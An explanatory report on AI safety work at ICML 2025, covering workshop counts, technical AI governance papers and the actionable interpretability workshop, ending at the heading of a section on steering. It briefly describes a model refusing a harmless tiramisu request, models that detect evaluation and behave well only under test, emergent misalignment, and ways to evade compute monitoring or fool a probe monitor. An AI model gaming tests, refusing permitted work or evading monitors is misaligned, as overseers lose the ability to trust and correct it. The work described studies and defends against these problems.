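# AI safety at ICML 2025 in Vancouver: technical AI governance, actionable interpretability and the position papers

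## The conference and where safety work appeared in it

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly conference on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data or by trial and error. It has run for over forty years and is among the most influential conferences in modern AI research, according to *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The 42nd ICML took place at the Vancouver Convention Center from 13 to 19 July 2025. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so an ICML paper adds roughly as much to a researcher's record as a journal article would in biology or economics.

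AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is one of many subjects at ICML. Three parts of it were visible in Vancouver. The survey researcher Frauke Kreuter defined the first, alignment, for an ICML invited talk as ensuring that AI acts in accordance with human values and societal norms. Interpretability is research that explains how an AI model arrives at its outputs, often by studying its internal workings. AI governance is the making, applying and enforcing of rules for AI. Technical AI governance supplies analysis and tools for that work. Soder and Wei's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* gives evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples.

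### Papers, workshops and socials

Most of ICML's prestige comes from its main track of peer-reviewed research papers. Authors submit eight pages plus references and appendices. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. ICML asks for original work whose claims rest on reproducible experiments or sound theory, and publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. According to ICML, over 99% of submissions in 2025 had at least three reviews by the time authors could respond. The call for papers lists safety under "Trustworthy Machine Learning", one of ten suggested topics, alongside causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy and robustness.

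Position papers also go through double-blind review and enter the proceedings, but they argue for a view about what the field should do. Reviewers judge whether the position is compelling and deserves more exposure, and ICML tells them that they need not agree with it. The title must state the position, and the body must include a section called "Alternative Views" that answers at least one serious opposing view. Suggested topics include regulation, such as licensing, disclosure and monitoring after release. Acceptance of a policy proposal therefore doesn't mean that its reviewers agreed with it. The format is also young. *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025) announced the first position track at NeurIPS, another of the field's large conferences, following ICML's tracks of 2024 and 2025.

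A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single theme, held in 2025 on the Friday or Saturday after the main sessions. Researchers propose workshops, ICML's workshop chairs choose among them, and the selected teams run their own calls for papers. ICML describes workshops as informal forums and wants them to lean towards new ideas and open problems. Researchers who present at a workshop without published proceedings may still submit the same work to the main track. A workshop paper is therefore closer to a progress report than to a finished publication, and its numbers warrant less trust.

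Socials are participant-led gatherings of about two hours, with no papers, and ICML's *Call for Socials and Mentoring Sessions* includes AI safety among its example themes. The programme also had twelve tutorials, which teach an established subject to newcomers. Three of the titles that Smith (2025) lists in *What's on the programme at #ICML2025?* are directly about safety: one on alignment methods for large language models, one on mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a network piece by piece) and one on jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules).

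### The size of the meeting

ICML received 12,107 main-track submissions for 2025, excluding those rejected without review, up 28% from the year before, according to an official email that a participant posted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*. It accepted 3,260 of them. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 73 position papers, about one for every 45 research papers, along with 33 workshops, 12 socials and more than 8,000 attendees, over 95% of them in person.

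The next ICML, in Seoul from 6 to 11 July 2026, was far bigger. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives its submissions and attendance, and *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) gives the number of workshop proposals for 2025 and 2026.

| | Vancouver, 2025 | Seoul, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main-track submissions | 12,107 | 24,661 |
| Accepted main-track papers | 3,260 (27%) | 6,552 (27%) |
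| Workshop proposals | about 150 | 247 |
| Workshops | 33 (about 22%) | 44 (18%) |
| Attendance | over 8,000 | 22,789 as of opening day |

The Seoul attendance figure is made up of 20,456 people in person and 2,333 online. In-person registration sold out for the first time at ICML. Submissions doubled, while the acceptance rate hardly changed. Workshop places grew by only a third, so competition for them, which was already stiffer than for the main track, increased.

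### Seven workshops out of 33

ICML's *Workshops* page gives an abstract for each of the 33 Vancouver workshops. Most have nothing to do with safety: there are workshops on vector databases, tokenization, smart buildings, wireless networks, audio and satellite images. To count the safety workshops one needs a rule, and the one applied here is that the abstract must present making AI safe, aligned, trustworthy or governable as a purpose of the whole meeting. A mention of safety in a list of possible topics is not enough. Seven workshops pass, or 21%:

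- Technical AI governance, which set out to close the gap between what policymakers want and the technical knowledge they need, and had both a technical and a policy specialist review each submission.
- Actionable interpretability, on turning findings about the insides of models into better design, training and deployment. Its organisers conceded that such findings "have rarely influenced real-world AI development".
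- Human feedback for alignment, which brought in psychologists and economists to build more realistic mathematical models of how people judge AI outputs, since developers train models on those judgments.
- Machine unlearning, the removal of particular data or harmful knowledge from a trained model. The organisers argued that the usual training from human feedback only suppresses bad outputs and leaves the knowledge where an attacker can extract it.
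- Reliable and responsible foundation models (large general-purpose models), covering faults such as hallucination and ways to measure harmful capabilities.
- Memorization, the tendency of models to store and leak details or whole samples from their training data. Some memorization is necessary for solving new and complex tasks, so the problem is one of balance.
- Training data and trustworthiness, on privacy violations, on bias, and on attackers who tamper with training data, for instance to plant a hidden trigger known as a backdoor.

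Some workshops are borderline under this rule. Actionable interpretability qualifies only narrowly, because its abstract lists alignment alongside robustness and performance in particular domains. Three more workshops mention safety but are not about it: those on agents that represent their behaviour as programs, agents that operate a computer, and agents trained across many separate data holders. Including them would raise the share to 30%. The workshops on unlearning, memorization and training data deal largely with privacy and copyright. If "AI safety" covers only dangerous capabilities and loss of control, all three could be excluded, leaving four workshops, or 12%.

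Some of the seven workshops came from overlapping communities. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic helped organise both the memorization workshop and the one on training data, and Mohit Bansal helped organise both the unlearning workshop and the one on responsible foundation models.

Judging by titles alone, nine of the 44 workshops in Seoul look like safety workshops: one each on technical AI governance, memorization, mechanistic interpretability, and pluralistic alignment (alignment with the differing values of many people), two on trustworthiness, one on the failure modes of agents, one on agents' safety and security, and one on compositional learning with "Safety" in its title. That is 20%, almost the same share as in Vancouver, but this count is rougher, and reading the abstracts could easily change the share by several points.

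These shares do not measure how many researchers care about safety, because the workshop chairs choose for variety. In its 2025 call, ICML used "AI Safety" as its example of a topic too broad to stand out from rival proposals, and advised applicants to find a narrower question. It also favoured first and second editions over long-running series, which helps a young field such as technical AI governance. More is known about the selection process for 2026. The two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, cut the 247 proposals to about 70 and then made the final choice themselves, without outside reviewers. They say their decisions reflected "our personal taste as scientists". At least 60 proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful. Such a procedure cuts popular subjects the most. If safety drew many similar proposals in 2025, the count of seven workshops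 understates the interest in it, but ICML has not published the list of proposals needed to check this.

### The invited talks

Two of the five invited talks at ICML 2025 were about alignment. Anca Dragan, who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind for well over a year, spoke on 17 July. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described the job as covering both the safety of current systems and "AGI safety and alignment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the broad abilities of a person.

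Dragan's talk, *What to optimize for*, was about choosing the goal of training. Training a model means adjusting it to lower a loss, which measures error, or raise a reward, which measures success, and much of machine learning consists of finding better ways to do this. Dragan called choosing the loss or reward the deeper and harder question, and traced it through a career that ran from robot arms to self-driving cars to Google's Gemini models. The official abstract mentions safety in two places. According to the abstract, Dragan's university lab studied how agents can do what people want "without unintended side effects", and that experience now helps in making Gemini a useful and safe collaborator.

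Fortune (2025) reported from Vancouver that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to maximise a reward, "was everywhere at ICML". Its example of a reward was the number of thumbs-up that human evaluators give a model's answers. The choice of reward matters because evaluators sometimes approve of answers that are flattering or confidently wrong, and a model trained harder on their approval will give more such answers.

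There is little evidence about the details of the talk. According to Conference Intel's *What to optimize for*, an AI-written review, Dragan distinguished three ways a reward can go wrong: people's feedback has systematic biases, it doesn't cover every situation, and language models that grade other models are fragile judges. All three are familiar problems and would fit the abstract, but an automated summary is weak evidence that Dragan raised them.

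Kreuter spoke the day before about whose values a system should follow and how anyone would find out. She proposed using decades of survey archives and international studies of values as benchmarks for AI systems, together with what survey researchers have learned about measurement error, question framing and unrepresentative samples. Dragan and Andreas Krause, both among the five invited speakers, also helped organise the workshop on human feedback, so this line of work had unusually prominent backing in Vancouver.

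### What the public record can show

The evidence about ICML 2025 comes from three places. ICML's site has the schedule, the abstracts and videos of some talks. The papers are on OpenReview, the platform for submitting and reviewing them. The workshops have their own sites and lists. Since 2025 ICML has published the reviews of every accepted paper, so a reader can see what objections reviewers raised to a safety paper and how its authors answered them.

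Reviews of rejected papers stay private unless the authors choose otherwise, and few do. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, a compilation of the public data, contains 162 rejected papers, though about 8,850 submissions were not accepted. This gap is the most serious limit on what a list of accepted papers can prove. If safety papers turn out to be a small fraction of the 3,260 accepted, the list can't show whether few were submitted or reviewers rejected an unusually large share of them.

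The accepted papers are also hard to sort by theme. Authors write their own keywords, and Paper Copilot's tally of the most frequent ones has separate entries for "Large Language Models" (132 papers), "large language models" (75), "Large Language Model" (59) and "LLM" (58). No safety term is among the top eight, but a paper on making language models refuse dangerous requests might well carry only one of those four labels. The statements on wider impact that ICML requires from research authors are of little help in sorting, because ICML supplies a stock sentence for papers with nothing particular to report.

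Full papers were due on 30 January 2025, so the main-track and position papers presented in July described work that was more than five months old. Workshop papers, which could be accepted until 9 June, are a better guide to what safety researchers were doing that summer, but they received lighter review.

Events outside the official programme are the least documented. ICML stated in 2026 that it had no official satellite meetings and that its site was the only reference for its programme. The only record of a gathering held elsewhere in the city during conference week may be what an audience member wrote. Schaeffer (2025), for instance, took running notes at a side event on society after AGI and wondered whether one of the talks was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong".

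## The first Workshop on Technical AI Governance

The workshop's organisers started from the complaint that governments adopt rules for AI before anyone has the tools to carry them out. In *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*, Lisa Soder, one of the eight organisers, wrote that policies exist on paper while regulators and AI companies often lack the technical means to implement them. She asked how they could monitor what models can do, make outside audits reliable, detect problematic training data, and halt dangerous AI activities. Soder had already spoken about this gap at ICML 2024. That talk drew on policy documents from the EU, the US and China, according to *Mind the gap*, a page from interface, the European think tank where she works.

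Watermarking is an example of the problem. A watermark is a hidden but detectable signal in AI-generated content, and several governments have endorsed its use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) points out that it's unclear whether current methods achieve what policymakers want, or how well they will hold up as AI improves, so a law requiring watermarks could fail even if every company obeyed it.

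Cases like this are the reason for the workshop's double review. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether a detector works but may not know whether a regulator has the legal power or the staff to use it.

### A map of the field

Four of the organisers (Reuel, Bucknall, Soder and Robert Trager) also co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, so its account of the field is a fair guide to what they had in mind. The paper excludes work whose direct aim is to make AI systems safer. A training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is therefore safety research, while a way for a regulator to check that a company used the method is technical governance.

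They arrange the field's problems by what one wants to do and what one wants to do it to. The targets are data, compute (the processing power used to train or run models), models and algorithms, and deployment. There are six "capacities":

| Capacity | Meaning | An open problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Making evaluations of models reliable |
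| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Giving third parties access to models |
| Verification | Checking claims about how developers built a system and how it behaves | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft, misuse and tampering | Preventing the theft of models |
| Operationalization | Turning laws and principles into technical procedures | Translating policy goals into requirements |
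| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development changes, and its effects | Predicting future developments |

Reuel and colleagues say that solving every problem on the map would not solve AI governance. Many of the tools are speculative, and some of the goals conflict, since wide access to a model makes it harder to secure. Tools for monitoring large AI projects could also let a government spy on people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes.

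### The programme

The workshop ran from nine to five on Saturday 19 July. ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) lists 27 papers, five of them with talk slots. At least two of the five were about compute. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured who owns these machines. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) asked whether chips could help enforce rules. Other speakers included Shayne Longpre, Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute, and Victor Ojewale, who has studied the tools that auditors use.

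The lunch break included office hours with the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ICML's *Extended Lunch Break / Poster Session / Office Hours* (2025). This was unusual for a machine-learning workshop, and it let researchers describe their tools to the kind of officials who might one day have to use them.

### Reporting flaws from outside the company

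Longpre addressed third-party evaluation, in which people outside the company that built an AI system test it. He and 33 co-authors proposed a standard report for flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a shared channel for sending reports to everyone concerned. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, and without a shared channel, whoever finds it has to notify each company separately.

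*FLARE-AI*, a 2026 follow-up by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, gives the best evidence of how badly flaw reporting worked. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. Existing reporting channels are often much narrower. Google's vulnerability reward programme accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google itself defines, and Google sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

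The survey covered 12 reporting systems. Three let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The form for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's had seven. Only one system gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal for a researcher to attach as evidence.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted detail. The resulting system, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. It produces a machine-readable report that the person filing it can send to several developers and incident databases at once.

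Security researchers tried the form on real flaws they had already found. That is a reasonable test of whether people can fill it in, but it doesn't show that companies will fix flaws faster. A form also can't provide the legal protection in the original proposal, which has to come from companies' terms of use or from legislation.

### Audits inside secure hardware

Formal audits have a different difficulty. A company doesn't want to hand its model to an auditor, and an auditor doesn't want to hand over the test, since the company could train the model on the answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed running the test inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave: a sealed section of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. It works like this:

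1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test, meaning both the questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. The enclave starts from publicly known software and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement of what software is running and which public key belongs to it.
3. The company and the auditor each check the signature. The company then sends its model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
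4. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall score. It publishes a signed record that ties the score to digital fingerprints (hashes) of the model and the test.
5. When a member of the public later uses the model, another enclave compares its fingerprint with the published record and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

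The auditor never sees the model, the company never sees the test, and the cloud provider that runs the machine sees neither. The signatures prove that a particular model got a given score on a given test and that the user is talking to that model, but they can't prove that the test was any good. A model that detected it was being evaluated, a possibility that Jord Nguyen and colleagues studied in another workshop paper, could behave well only during the test and still earn a valid certificate.

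The protocol also has a loophole of its own. Enclaves are short of memory, so a company may compress its model inside one, have the compressed version audited, and deploy the full version. The signed record proves that one came from the other, which is weaker than proving that they behave alike. In the prototype, which used a small Llama model with eight billion parameters, the compressed version got 51.4% on a multiple-choice test and the uncompressed one 58.9%. (Some of this difference came from the length of text each version could handle.)

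Running a model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip normally used. Schnabl and colleagues report prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Their introduction puts the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as five times, though these couldn't yet spread a large model over several chips.

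Everyone must still trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Repeating the audit on hardware from several makers would make the score more credible, but then breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the model or the test.

### Do rules based on compute have a future?

Compute is attractive to regulate because chips are physical objects that governments can count. EU rules single out models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and US rules have used a threshold of 10^26. Whether such thresholds will keep working depends on how much of an advantage the biggest computers give their owners. Two of the workshop's papers support different conclusions about this.

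Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally. Hardware cost and power needs each roughly doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts. At 40% of its theoretical speed, the rate Pilz and colleagues use for training runs, it would have passed the 10^26 threshold in about two weeks.

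Ownership changed just as fast, with companies' share of the total performance rising from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The US had about 75% and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Converting every system into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip raises the ratio to nearly eight to one, so the size of the American lead is only a rough estimate. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and its coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. The shift towards companies is much too large to result from these gaps, especially since governments disclose more about their machines than companies do.

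So far this looks encouraging for regulators, who would have only a few very large owners to watch. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the owners' advantage won't last. They use a standard scaling law for the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a function of training compute C:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years, the leader is spending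 about 340,000 times as much, and the gap has fallen to 0.09.

By the same equations, the small developer falls further behind the leader in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. It needs 1.93 years to get as far as the leader gets in one, so it reaches the leader's five-year level after almost ten years and the leader's ten-year level after more than nineteen. If the worry is a specific dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, a regulator should care about the delay rather than the gap in loss. Gundlach and colleagues themselves describe a "governance window" in which only large organisations have the strongest models.

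A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they improve 2.8-fold a year, in a little over two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with under 10^25 operations, and the threshold would miss models as capable as those that prompted it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest regulating data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead, or greatly expanding the capacity to monitor AI systems.

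Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models at any price. But when they used parameter count as a stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. They also concede that their argument is about models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns from, and in a contest between opponents a tiny advantage may decide who wins.

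A later paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), extends the framework to the compute a model uses while answering. Here too, performance tends to rise and then flatten. The paper also discusses an actor who spends a growing budget on more tasks, with the same effort on each. The owner of 200,000 chips can run far more copies of a model than a small developer can, even if the copies are no better, and I find no diminishing return in loss that would cancel this advantage.

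### What halting AI development would require

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, went well beyond thresholds. The three work at MIRI, and they asked what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI development altogether, should they decide to. They listed 35 possible measures and graded how ready the technology for each one is. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. Their grades add up as follows:

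| Group of measures | High | Medium | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating chips | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Controlling chip manufacture | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring compute | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Monitoring models and developers | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting the spread of models | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overseeing research | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 8 |

Espionage, shutting down chip factories and tracking the whereabouts of leading researchers all get high grades, which don't measure political feasibility.

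Barnett and colleagues then checked which measures five plans depend on. Three came from other writers, including one in which states threaten sabotage to deter each other from building destabilising AI, and two were new. Under "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after serious harm, and then have to monitor compute worldwide. Under the "Chip Production Moratorium", they halt production of new AI chips. Rivals could verify this fairly easily because only a few dozen advanced factories are relevant. All five plans need substantial control over compute, and most rely on at least some technology with a low grade.

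The moratorium is the simplest of the five, and Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on existing chips or research. This is hard to reconcile with the rate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume. At 2.8-fold a year, the chips already in use would be about 30,000 times as effective after ten years. The moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades only if algorithmic progress slowed sharply once the supply of new chips stopped. This is possible, since researchers need compute for their experiments.

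Three of the eight low grades went to measures built into chips, the subject of O'Gara and colleagues. They examined four mechanisms:

- Signed workload reports. Meters on the chip record how much computation it does, and the chip signs the figures so that an inspector can trust them. An operator could add pointless calculations to disguise a training run, or split the run among several data centres.
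- Limits on cluster size. Each chip exchanges data only with approved partners, which keeps anyone from assembling a large training cluster without permission. But an attacker who compromised a few chips could use them as bridges between supposedly separate clusters.
- Location checks. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the time the chip takes to reply gives an estimate of how far away it is.
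- Offline licences. The chip works only with a licence from a regulator, and the licence expires after a set amount of computation.

The most serious objection is tampering, since the chip's owner has physical access to it and may be a well-funded state. Another is privacy, because a chip that transmits information about its user could expose trade secrets or help a government suppress legitimate activity. O'Gara and colleagues accept both objections and treat them as research problems. They reply that the measures would affect very few people, because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They also suggest that reliable location checks could spare some countries from export controls, though they admit that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing ones. They argue for starting early because new chip features take years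 to reach the market.

### The second edition, in Seoul

The workshop returned at ICML 2026 in July. MIRI's Technical Governance Team had six papers there, which show how its work had developed. They may not be typical of the other papers at the workshop, since MIRI wants an international agreement to restrict AI training.

Two of the six continue the 2025 paper on halting AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait, as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. The 2025 paper had listed four measures for overseeing AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that a country is keeping to limits on such research, from search warrants to reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

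The remaining four are closer to engineering, and several address weaknesses already visible in Vancouver. O'Gara and colleagues had warned that training across scattered clusters could one day undermine chip-based rules. Robi Rahman simulated this and, according to MIRI, found that under $4 billion of hardware, arranged in groups too small to trigger monitoring, could pass the 10^26 threshold. Evading a rule this way would be expensive, but less so than the estimated price of Colossus. Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari also built a classifier that recognises training from a chip's memory and power use, without reading the data on it, and described how to make versions that catch disguised training.

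Naci Cankaya and four co-authors worked on the problem of trust that Schnabl and colleagues had left open. They proposed tapping every cable into and out of a data centre and storing fingerprints of the traffic elsewhere, so that inspectors and owners need not trust the same processor. Cankaya's other paper won the workshop's best paper award. An inspector can check what a data centre is doing by running the same inputs again, but small numerical differences between machines normally make the results diverge. Someone trying to cheat could hide information in the discrepancy. Cankaya showed that most of this apparent randomness comes from how the developer has set up the hardware and software. An inspector who knows the setup can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

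## The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability

The interpretability workshop met on Saturday 19 July, the same day as the governance workshop. Its organisers complained that the field has little influence on real AI systems, and they later expanded on this in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post to a paper. Interpretability researchers publish hundreds of papers a year, but others mostly cite this work for its ideas and seldom credit it with changing how they train, design or test a model.

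In its call for papers, the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) therefore asked for practical applications and for comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting (giving a model written instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples). It also invited arguments that interpretability shouldn't aim at practical use at all. Authors could present papers already accepted to the main track again after a light check for relevance, so some posters had passed a much stricter review than others.

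### Talks and posters

Been Kim of Google DeepMind opened with a talk on new words for understanding AI. Sarah Schwettmann spoke about using AI systems to investigate other AI systems, and Byron Wallace asked "What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?" Eric Wong, the last invited speaker, argued in *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge* that doctors and scientists had stayed away from interpretability because they couldn't tell what an explanation meant or what to do with it. As remedies, Wong proposed explanations with mathematical guarantees, and benchmarks that measure how well an explanation fits an expert's way of thinking. Fazl Barez, Naomi Saphra, Samuel Marks and Kyle Lo then held a panel discussion.

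ICML's programme lists 89 posters, whose titles repeatedly mention probes, steering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All three techniques work on activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect some property of the input or the model's state. Steering alters activations to change what the model does. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active "features", which researchers then try to interpret.

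The count below uses only poster titles. A poster counts under a technique if its title contains the technique's name or a close variant, such as "steers", and under medicine if its title mentions patients, health care or a medical speciality. A poster can count under several themes.

| Theme | Posters out of 89 |
| --- | --- |
| Steering | 13 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 9 |
| Probes | 5 |
| Unlearning | 4 |
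| Medicine | 4 |

The number of posters on medicine rises to six with one on brain recordings and another on treatment doses. Only 27 posters fall under any of the five themes, and the rest cover other subjects, including speech, recommender systems and image generators. The workshop's own list has seven fewer posters, and 20 of the posters on that list are online only.

A few posters studied behaviour that especially worries safety researchers. Jord Nguyen and colleagues applied probes and steering to models' awareness of being tested. Anna Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely.

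Steering was the most common theme and had the most discouraging results. Its popularity is unsurprising, since it is the most direct way to turn a finding about a model's internals into a change in its behaviour.

### Kim's case for new words

Kim had already made the argument in a position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which starts from the premise that people and models have different concepts. If a researcher finds a part of a network that responds to happy or angry text and labels it "sentiment", the label encourages people to assume that the model's concept matches the human one. A new word would remind them to check. The paper's best example of a concept that only a machine had comes from chess, where other researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

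To create a word, Hewitt and colleagues add it to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using pairs of better and worse answers. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the word. They tried this with Google's Gemma model:

- Length. Gemma never produced answers as long as the prompt demanded. When a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request, many more answers had the right length.
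- Diversity. Asked to guess a number from one to nine, Gemma nearly always said five or seven, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten. A trained word for diversity made the guesses far more varied.
- Quality. They trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had scored highly. Requests for extremely "good" answers, in this new sense, got an average score of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, and requests for extremely "not good" ones got 3.2. Asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds.

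The experiments on length and diversity show that a trained word can control a model better than a plain request does. That is useful, but English already has words for both concepts, so the experiments don't show that people lack the vocabulary to understand the model. Only the third word conveys a concept from the model to people, and the evidence for it is weak. The difference in scores is modest, and people still have to work out what the word means from the answers it produces.

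Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection that existing words are enough. They accept that a long description might capture any concept, but reply that people couldn't easily reuse it or combine it with others, just as conversation would suffer without a word for "house". They expect larger models to diverge from human concepts, not converge on them as others predict, because a system that outperforms people must have knowledge that people lack.

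### Monitoring conversations and predicting mistakes

The workshop's clearest success was a way to monitor a chatbot with little extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. A company could have a second language model read every conversation, but that takes much more computation than a probe, which reuses activations the chatbot already computes.

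The researchers trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations invented by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets that included medical notes, mental-health posts and attempts to elicit harmful answers. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The best probes averaged above 0.91, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the compute. Larger models given only a written prompt did better than the probes.

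The results are less impressive when false alarms matter. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations trigger an alarm, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, then out of 10,000 conversations the probe would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 99. McKenzie and colleagues accept that neither the probe nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They recommend letting the probe screen everything and sending the cases it is least sure about to a language model. This was as accurate as using the language model alone and took a half to a third of the computation. The saving is worthwhile but far less than a millionfold, because the language model still accounts for nearly all of the computation.

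GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues removed the cases it found ambiguous, so real conversations would probably be harder for the probe. Single words could also fool the probe. It gave a high score to a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency" exit, and it missed prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". Even so, the team compared the probe with what a company would otherwise use, which few interpretability papers do.

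Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a model will answer wrongly on unfamiliar inputs. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly like this:

1. On questions the model answers correctly, find where it stores an intermediate result, for example whether the price is above the lower bound.
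2. Give the model a new question and copy its intermediate result into runs on the earlier questions.
3. Check whether the answers change as they should. If they do, the model probably handled the new question by its usual method, and its answer is probably right.

Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy on the price task from 96% to 91%. The model's confidence predicted poorly which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.63, while counterfactual simulation reached 0.86. Across ten such alterations to the five tasks, counterfactual simulation performed best in eight and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

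The method requires someone to already know how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues took these accounts from earlier research, but none exists for most real uses. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, their method scored 0.785, while plain confidence scored 0.810. The search in the first step is becoming easier to assess, though. MIB, a benchmark presented both in the main track and at the workshop, compares methods for finding where a network stores such intermediate results and which of its parts carry out a task.

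### The trouble with steering

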